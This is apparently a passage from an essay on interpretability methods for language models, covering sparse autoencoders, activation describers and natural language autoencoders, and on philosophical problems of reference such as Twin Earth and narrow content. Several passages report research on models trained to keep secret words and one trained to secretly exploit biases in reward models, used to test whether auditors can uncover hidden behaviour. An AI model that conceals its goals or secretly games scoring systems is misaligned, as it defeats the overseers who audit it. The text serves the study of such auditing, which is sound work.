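A more practical objection to sparse autoencoders is that ordinary probes often work at least as well. In 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues compared classifiers trained on autoencoder features with classifiers trained directly on a model's activations, and found that using the features gave no consistent advantage. Korznikov and colleagues cite this study and others from the same year in which autoencoders generalised poorly or did badly on practical tasks.

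Defenders can reply that an autoencoder may find a property nobody had considered, whereas a probe needs labelled examples of a property someone already suspects. Neither of the groups that used random baselines rejects autoencoders. Heap and colleagues say that autoencoders may still capture information found only in trained models, and Korznikov and colleagues offer their restricted autoencoders as a standard that better designs should have to beat.

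A feature with a suggestive label still needs a test that doesn't depend on the label. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) gives a good example from Anthropic's work on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a feature labelled "Texas" becomes active before the model answers "Austin". When Anthropic's researchers suppressed this feature and activated one for California instead, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

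This is better evidence for the label than a feature that makes a model keep mentioning Texas would be, because the new answer depends on the relation between a state and its capital. One limitation is that the features belong to a substitute network that the researchers trained to imitate the original one. Šekrst and Geld accept that the check is still partly independent, since the original model produced the answer "Sacramento".

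### Putting an activation into another prompt

Activation describers use free text instead of a dictionary of features. Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024) does this with activation patching. A researcher takes an activation from one run and inserts it into a second run on a prompt such as "The name of the city is", then treats the model's continuation as a description of the activation. This requires no further training if both runs use the same model.

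Pan and colleagues' LatentQA, also from 2024, trains a model to answer questions about activations. The training data came from conversations in which the assistant had hidden instructions on how to behave, such as to talk like a pirate, so the researchers already knew the right answers to questions about its behaviour.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended LatentQA to about a million training examples of several kinds. Besides questions about hidden instructions, the examples included yes-or-no questions about a text and a task of predicting the words just before or after a stretch of activations. The prediction task needs no human labels, so any text can supply examples. An activation oracle receives a prompt that contains placeholder tokens and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" If h is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder and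 v is the activation under study, the researchers replace h with

h + ‖h‖(v/‖v‖).

This adds v after rescaling it to the length of h, which lets the oracle accept activations of very different sizes.

### Reading a secret word

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Twenty of these were versions of Gemma 2 that played a game like Taboo. Each model gave hints about one word, such as "moon", without saying it, and the word did not appear in its training data for the game. Karvonen's team gave a model a prompt meant to draw out the word and received a harmless reply. They then passed the model's activations to the oracle and asked it for the word.

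The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. When a model was secretly following a coded instruction, the oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, and the best earlier method did so 52% of the time. Writing "The secret is" and letting the model finish the sentence takes much less compute and is competitive with the oracle. The oracle matched or beat the best techniques of this sort on two of the three kinds of secret.

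The oracle's success in the word game is hard to explain as guesswork. The researchers had trained the oracle on the original Gemma, never on a version that kept a secret, and the secret word did not appear in the text. Apart from any lucky guesses, the oracle must have got the word from the activations.

But when an oracle is wrong 79% of the time, there is little reason to trust any single answer, and nobody had trained this one to express doubt. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that, in a test of oracles for another model, about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. A partial remedy it describes is to ask the oracle the same question several times and keep an answer only if the oracle gives it most of the time.

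The test also doesn't show whether the state behind the secret was about the moon or only about the word "moon". The goal of the game is to guess a word, so a state that stood only for the word would have been enough.

### Passing the test from the text alone

A describer's success is harder to interpret when the answer can be inferred from the text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) re-examined six tasks that researchers had used to evaluate Patchscopes and LatentQA. In one task, the model under study is given text about a country, such as the United States, and the describer has to name the country's currency from the model's activations.

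Li and colleagues gave a language model the original text and the question, without any activations. Their averages over the six tasks were:

| Model | Text alone | LatentQA training | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.27 |

A describer doesn't see the text but may be able to reconstruct it from the activations. Li and colleagues trained a separate model to do this, then answered the questions using only the reconstructed text. On most of the tasks, this worked about as well as the describer trained on LatentQA. A describer could therefore recover the words "United States" and supply "dollar" from its own knowledge. Its correct answer would then not be evidence that the model under study had represented the dollar.

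Researchers trained models on biographies of invented people to test whether a describer uses its own knowledge or that of the model under study. In the first set, the details fitted what a reader might expect from each person's name, and the describer trained on LatentQA named the right country 72% of the time. Shuffling the details among the people reduced this to 3%. In a third set, the researchers made up the countries, foods and other details too. The describer then scored 0% on all six questions, although the model under study had learned the answers.

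In a reversed version of the experiment, the describer had been trained on facts about the invented people and the model under study had not. The describer still named the right favourite food 45% of the time and the right country 12% of the time. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so guessing might explain the result for countries but could hardly explain the one for food. The describer had apparently identified a name from the activations and answered from its own training.

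Karvonen and colleagues got better results on their own version of the shuffled test. With three openly available models, accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained describer to about 14% for their oracles, and with Claude 3.5 Haiku it reached 35%. Better training seems to help describers read facts that are missing from the text. The low figures may also be partly due to the models under study. These models answered more than 80% of open questions about the invented people but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions, so they may not have stored the facts very robustly.

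To keep the question from influencing the description, *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) uses one model to turn an activation into text before anyone asks a question, and another to answer from that text alone. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) keeps the candidate answers the same but replaces the original activation with a different one. If the ranking of the answers doesn't change, the method was not responding to the activation. Neither control rules out a describer that reconstructs the input text and answers from general knowledge. Testing with facts that only the model under study has learned is a better way to rule this out.

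### From activation to text and back

In May 2026, Anthropic published a method that doesn't require questions with known answers. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, a summary for general readers, explains that nobody can directly check a description of an activation because nobody knows what the activation encodes. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) therefore judge a description by whether another model can use it to rebuild the activation.

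They start with two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a few short paragraphs, z. The second, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and produces a vector R(z). The researchers train both copies together to reduce the average of

‖h − R(z)‖².

They report how much of the variation in activations the reconstructions capture. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means doing no better than always producing the average activation. Their systems for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

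This objective does not require z to make sense to people, so the two copies could succeed by developing a private code. To discourage this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries written by another Claude model, then penalised the verbaliser for departing too far from what it had learned. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so the information seems to be mostly in the ordinary meaning of the words.

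The method also lets researchers change an activation by editing its description. Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description of its activation at the end of that line suggested that it was planning to use "rabbit". The researchers replaced "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse", used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors, and added the difference between the vectors to the model's activation. At a suitable strength, this produced the new rhyme about half the time, though some of the lines were odd.

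In a second experiment, the user asked for an odd number while the system prompt contained a rule that rewarded even numbers. The model normally gave an even number. When the researchers edited a description so that even numbers were "penalised" instead of "rewarded", and changed the activation to match, the model became much more likely to give an odd number. This is stronger evidence than the rhyme experiment, because the edit didn't mention the answer it produced. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce the experiment through Anthropic's public service.

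### Identifying a state without describing it truly

The descriptions often contain false statements. One description of a text about Korean history falsely stated that the text referred to a particular royal chronicle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. The proportion of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved.

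Šekrst and Geld argue that the objective itself is weak because it scores a description by how well the state's vector can be reconstructed from it, without testing whether the description is right about what the state does. They imagine a description that connects a state with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to reconstruct the vector. Replacing the second part with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new words changed the reconstructed vector.

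They compare such descriptions with Kripke's point that a description can fix what a term refers to without giving its meaning, as the length of a stick in Paris once did for "one metre". A closer parallel may be another of Kripke's examples, in which two people see Smith raking leaves and mistake him for Jones. When they talk about "Jones", they understand each other because they have made the same mistake. A verbaliser and a reconstructor that were trained together could likewise both match a false sentence to the same activation.

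Some evidence suggests that truth helps reconstruction. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from descriptions, removing true claims hurt reconstruction more on average than removing false ones. But removing false claims related to the text also hurt it more than removing unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld take this to mean that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim comes rather than to whether it is true. All the deleted claims were about the text, and nobody has tested in this way whether true claims about the model's own processing improve the reconstruction score.

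In one of Anthropic's case studies, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. Descriptions of the model's internal states suggested that it took the user to be a native Russian speaker even before the message mentioned vodka. This clue led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language.

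The method helped researchers find the cause, but this does not confirm that the state was about the user. With such data, the useful thing for a model to predict was the language of the answer. A state that represented only "the reply will be in Russian" would explain the behaviour equally well, and a verbaliser trained on fluent summaries might still have described it as a story about the user's background.

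Knowledge in the describer's own weights can mislead researchers here too. In another test, automated auditors had to find out why a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku behaved strangely. Its developers had trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study of biases in the systems that score AI models' answers, and had taught it to exploit those biases secretly. Auditors using the new method could identify the cause without access to the training data, and the descriptions sometimes named the study. But the describer had started as a copy of the same model, so it had learned about the study too.

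The describer could have added the name from memory. That may not matter to an auditor, who wants to know what the model has learned, but it does matter to someone who wants to know what one activation is about. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a describer trained for one model also works on lightly retrained versions of it, with little loss in reconstruction. Researchers could therefore use a describer that had never encountered the secret, as in the word game.

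### What more training improves

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, built tests around information that a model seems to have but cannot easily report. For example, they asked Qwen3-8B to judge when a passage of prose was written or what the writer's native language was. The model was usually more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the passage. Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, did far better from the passage alone, so the passage contained the information even though Qwen3-8B could not put it into words. The result of a text-only control therefore depends on which model reads the text.

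The researchers improved the method by giving the verbaliser activations from 28 layers instead of one, which helped it find some secret words that were easier to read in early layers. They also added a short final stage of training that rewarded true claims in the descriptions and penalised false ones, as judged by another model. This made claims about the text considerably more accurate, but when the researchers did it throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The judging model could check only claims that the text confirmed or contradicted, so this training does not directly protect against false claims about the reasoning of the model being described.

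After the first 100 rounds of training on reconstruction, the descriptions became worse at indicating a passage's date or the technique the model was using to solve a math problem, although reconstruction continued to improve. None of the changes made the descriptions better at showing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done without the hint.

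Even perfect reconstruction would not guarantee that a description picked out the right thing. If a model, like Luke, had learned only the false claim about Peano, a verbaliser might describe its state as "the logician who proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The reconstructor could recover the activation almost exactly, since the phrase contains all the information that the model associates with the name. But the phrase describes Gödel rather than Peano.

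## Could two internally identical models be about different things?

A thought experiment based on Twin Earth, Putnam's planet where XYZ takes the place of H2O, suggests that no method can always identify what a model's words refer to by examining only the model's internal states. Even better activation describers may therefore make mistakes like describing Gödel instead of Peano.

### One text, two planets

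Suppose a company on Earth trains a language model on everything that people had written in English by 1750, and a company on Twin Earth does the same there. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* tells the story, Twin Earth is exactly like Earth except for the liquid, so the two collections of text match letter for letter. The date matters because later texts would differ, with chemists writing "H2O" on one planet and "XYZ" on the other. The companies also use the same program, the same hardware and the same random seed, the number that fixes the model's starting weights and the order of the training text. The argument then has five steps:

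1. Training is a calculation, so the same program, text and seed produce the same weights.
2. Two models with the same weights compute the same activations for any prompt.
3. Every probe, sparse autoencoder or activation describer therefore gives the same reading for both models.
4. If externalism is true of models' words, "water" refers to H2O when the first model writes it and to XYZ when the second does.
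5. So no method that receives only a model's weights and activations can give the right referent for both.

Let h stand for all the weights and activations, which are the same in both models. A method for working out the referent from h would be a function F, and F(h) would have to be H2O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. But a function can't have two values for one input. Talking to the models would not help either, because they give the same answers.

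The argument works better for models than for people. *The Components of Content* (Chalmers 2002) acknowledges that Oscar and his counterpart in Putnam's story are only "more or less" duplicates, because one has H2O in his body and the other has XYZ. A model's weights are numbers, so two models can have exactly the same weights.

The fourth step depends on models' words referring. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that "water" refers to nothing in either model's output, so there is no difference in reference for the internal states to leave out. The argument is also about words, and extending it to activations requires a theory on which a model's history helps determine their content. According to teleosemantics, for example, matching states in the two models could differ in content because training selected the first model's state for carrying information about H2O and the second's for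 carrying information about XYZ. But if a model's states represent only statistics about text, they have the same content on both planets, because the text is the same.

The argument doesn't apply to some words. In *Twin-Earthability and Internalism*, David Chalmers calls a word "Twin-Earthable" if someone can use it without deferring to other people and a duplicate's matching use could still apply to something else. "Water" is Twin-Earthable but "zero" is not, so the argument gives no reason to doubt that internal states could settle what a model means by "zero". The argument applies most clearly to names and natural-kind words, which are also the words the causal theory explains best.

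### Watermarks

Cappelen and Dever reach a similar conclusion about people. Two believers can have the same internal computational organisation but different beliefs if one grew up surrounded by water and the other by a different clear liquid. Cappelen and Dever compare looking for content in a network's calculations to looking for a banknote's value in its threads, molecules or atoms. The value can't be found there because it depends on how people treat the note. They conclude that nobody can find a system's content by looking at its internal computational structure.

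That conclusion is stronger than the twin argument supports. When a cashier checks the structure of a £20 note by holding it up to the light, the watermark is good evidence of the note's value, even though it isn't what makes the note valuable. Similarly, activations could be good evidence of what a word refers to if the two normally go together. The twins show that identical activations can accompany different referents, but not that this happens often. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) raises a more ordinary possibility, that models with different designs might have similar internal geometry while responding to different properties of their input.

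### Peano and Gödel in three numbers

A misinformed model's activations can match one man while the name it uses refers to another, even without a second planet. Suppose a researcher uses three numbers between 0 and 1 to record how strongly a model associates a name with the proof that arithmetic is incomplete, with axioms for arithmetic, and with Vienna, where Gödel worked. She also draws up an accurate profile of each man. All the numbers here are invented.

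| Profile | Incompleteness | Axioms | Vienna |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's "Peano" | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Gödel | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Peano | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |

She compares profiles by their cosine similarity, which is a·b/(‖a‖‖b‖). For the model's "Peano" and Gödel, this is

(0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8) / (√1.17 × √1.46) ≈ 0.99.

For the model's "Peano" and the real Peano, it is

(0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0) / (√1.17 × √0.82) ≈ 0.27.

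If the researcher chooses the closest match, she will conclude that the model is writing about Gödel. But according to the causal theory, the model's word refers to Peano, for the same reason that Luke's does. Measuring more attributes might not help, because if the model had learned Gödel's whole life story under the wrong name, a longer profile would only match Gödel more closely.

The researcher might object that she has ignored the best clue, the word "Peano" itself. Activations usually carry information about which word a model is reading, so she could add a fourth number that is 1 for anyone called "Peano" and 0 for anyone else. The similarity would then be 0.73 with Gödel and 0.63 with Peano, so Gödel would still be the closer match. If she gave the name more weight by using 2 instead of 1, the scores would be 0.47 and 0.85, and she would get the right answer.

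But she would get it because she already knew whom people call "Peano" and decided that this should outweigh everything else. The result would therefore depend on the history of the name, through her knowledge of it. The fourth number would also be useless if two people had the same name.

### Whose words are on the label?

Labels on probes depend on the researcher's knowledge of language in the same way. Suppose a researcher on each planet collects passages, marks the ones about what she calls "water", and trains a probe on her planet's model. Their probes are identical, and each researcher calls hers a water probe. But the label refers to H2O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth, because the researchers' word "water" has a different history on each planet.

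Cappelen and Dever's account of training suggests a reply. In their credit-scoring example, people labeled each training case as high risk or low risk, and training rewarded the network for agreeing with the labels. Cappelen and Dever propose that this anchors the network's output to the property of being high risk. If they are right, a probe's output could be about water, since people also train probes on examples they have labeled by hand. But this would give content to the probe's output, not to the activation the probe reads, because the model that produces the activation was trained without those labels.

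Sparse autoencoders find features without marked examples, but someone still has to name the features. *Sparse CLIP* (2026), which describes a model that matches pictures with text, names each feature after the words that activate it most, from a list of 98,619. The "British" feature is active on pictures of British money, buildings and food, while its top words are mostly city names. "British" is a sensible summary, but it uses the vocabulary of people who already sort things by country. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) calls this kind of limit an "ontological wall", meaning that researchers can interpret a model only through their own way of dividing the world into objects and properties.

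A label can also make a pattern in the text look like a class of things. In *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), GPT-4o-mini labelled one feature "Rosetta & Rose Entities". One of the sentences that activated it most was about software called Rosetta, and another was about someone who attended Rosemont Elementary. Those two sentences may have little in common except the letters "Rose", but the word "entities" suggests that the feature is about things in the world.

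Even careful experiments have not solved this problem. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, is impressed by the evidence that the Othello model uses an internal board, but says that precisely what it represents "remains up for grabs". It may represent an abstract board, since the model never received input from a real one. He lists some possible sources of meaning for language models: the sentences they receive, training under human supervision, or only what is inside the model. In the last case, both twins would have the same content.

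### What the twins share

The twins do seem to have something in common, since both will write that water freezes in winter and that thirsty people want it. Some philosophers think that what they share is narrow content. In *The Nature of Narrow Content*, Chalmers defines a state's content as narrow if every possible internal duplicate of the state's owner has a corresponding state with the same content. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language*, Chalmers and Gabriel Segal have developed versions of narrow content that may survive the usual externalist objections.

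Chalmers treats the narrow content of a thought as a function from scenarios to truth values. A scenario is a complete way the world might turn out, with one person and one time marked as its centre to settle what "I" and "now" pick out. Suppose Oscar thinks that there is water in his pool. If the seas, the lakes and his pool all turn out to contain H2O, or all turn out to contain XYZ, he should conclude that he was right. But if the seas and lakes contain XYZ and only his pool contains H2O, he should conclude that he was wrong. His counterpart should reach the same three verdicts, and Chalmers argues that they would agree about every other scenario too. Their thoughts therefore have the same narrow content, although one is about H2O and the other about XYZ.

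Narrow content need not be a list of facts like the three-number profile. Chalmers says that for someone who defers to others about elms, "elm" picks out roughly whatever the people around her call "elm". He also allows that the narrow content of "Gödel" may include a causal condition, so that a man counts as Gödel in a scenario only if he has the right causal connection to the person at its centre. By the same reasoning, the narrow content of the misinformed model's "Peano" might be something like "the man at the start of the chain that brought me this name". This description would pick out Peano and not Gödel, but only for someone who knew where the chain began.

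It is less clear how to apply this to a model. Chalmers defines narrow content by what an ideally rational thinker should conclude about each scenario. Researchers could approximate this by describing scenarios to a model and asking whether there is water in the pool. But they would still need to find the internal states responsible for the model's answers.

### A log of a model's thoughts

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers need to identify a model's propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is the case. Knowing which concepts are active is not enough. If the concepts of killing and of humans are both active, the model might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". A model that represents banks as often refusing loans to some group might believe that they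 do or have this as a goal. To avoid arguing about whether models have minds, Chalmers extends the term "propositional attitude" to simpler states, including a thermostat's representation of the current temperature and its goal of reaching another.

He proposes a long-term project called thought logging, in which a system would record a model's attitudes as they occur. In his example, a chess program's log would list its goal of winning, its 0.8 confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then its goal of making that move. Such a log would be much more useful than a list of active features, but no existing method can produce one reliably. Sparse autoencoders, for example, mostly find concepts without showing how the model combines them.

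The problem of the twins returns because a log consists of sentences, and "Judges that there is water in the pool" would appear in both twins' logs. Chalmers recognises this and suggests that the log could use facts about the model's environment, record only narrow content, or replace words such as "water" with descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here". In 1974, the philosopher David Lewis had proposed a format for such entries that included the context and whose language the sentence belonged to. Those details would distinguish the twins, but they would have to come from outside the model.

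Narrow content is enough to predict what a model will write, because the twins respond to every prompt in the same way. It can be more useful than wide content. Chalmers notes that edits to a model's facts can affect "cheese" and "fromage" separately, so an edited model might say something about cheese in English and deny it in French. A log of narrow contents could list the two words separately and show which answer to expect in each language, whereas a log of wide contents would show only that the model contradicts itself. Narrow content should also be enough for most checks on whether a model plans to deceive its users, since these depend on its goals and beliefs and rarely on facts about its surroundings, such as the chemistry of water.

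Descriptions need more care with models than with people. "The clear liquid around the model" might pick out the coolant in a data centre. "The liquid that the writers of the training text called 'water'" would be better and would be accurate on both planets, but it identifies the liquid only for a reader who knows who the writers were. For the misinformed model's "Peano", the obvious description, "the man who proved that arithmetic is incomplete", would help predict what the model writes next, but using it in the log would wrongly identify the man as Gödel.

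### Adding the history

Sometimes people need to know whom a claim is about. Suppose a chatbot writes that Dr Ellis lost her licence for fraud, because it has confused her with another doctor. Its internal profile for "Dr Ellis" might match the other doctor almost perfectly, and the sentence would be true of him. But the claim is about Dr Ellis, and she could lose patients because of it. We cannot identify her from narrow content alone, however well it predicts the chatbot's next sentence.

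One solution is to give the interpreter more evidence. Chalmers counts a network's history among the facts someone could use to work out its attitudes, along with its weights, activations, inputs and outputs. The twin argument doesn't rule this out, since F(h, history) can differ between Earth and Twin Earth.

However, the training files are not enough, because the twins' files are identical too. The files differ in where they came from, including who wrote them and which liquid those people drank. To find out whom the chatbot's "Dr Ellis" refers to, an investigator would need to trace the name to its source documents and work out whom their authors meant. Most of this is ordinary interpretation of people, and none of it requires looking at activations. If several doctors share the name, she would also need to know which one the user was asking about. Chalmers accepts that it isn't obvious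 in advance which facts about the environment to include, and that some may be unknown.

A model's history may also fail to determine a single referent for a word. Mandelkern and Linzen accept in a footnote that a model may belong to many speech communities, because its training text is so varied, and that this may make its reference very indeterminate. They think the same happens to people on a smaller scale. If a company trained a model on equal amounts of text from Earth and Twin Earth, the model's word "water" might not refer determinately to either liquid unless a user's message settled which one.

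### One shared world

In practice, researchers live in the same world as the people who wrote the training text, and they usually speak the same language. The word "water" therefore has the same history in a researcher's label as in a model's output, and it does no harm for the label to take its reference from the researcher. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) accepts that "water" has different meanings on Earth and Twin Earth, but says that the real question is "to whom". The difference doesn't affect people who all live on the same planet.

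This is a good defence of most everyday labelling. Grzankowski imagines two mortgage models that both reject every Hispanic American applicant. One represents and uses applicants' ethnicity, while the other responds to a bizarre, financially irrelevant property that happens to coincide with it. Inspection could tell the two models apart because they differ internally, and the difference could matter a great deal to a bank or a court. A researcher who labels the first model's state "ethnicity" relies on sharing a world and a language with the people who wrote the data, and has no reason to worry about Twin Earth.

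But sharing a world does not help with Peano or Dr Ellis, because those mix-ups happen within one world and one language. It also does not ensure that everyone uses a word for the same thing. British and American writers both use "robin" for a bird with a red breast, but the American bird is a different species, a large thrush. "A robin was singing in the garden" could appear in both countries and be about a different bird in each. A British researcher who found a feature for robins might take it to be about the British bird when much of the text behind it was about the American one. A model may well have different internal states for the two birds, since the surrounding text often differs, but the researcher would have to know which country each passage came from to label those states correctly.
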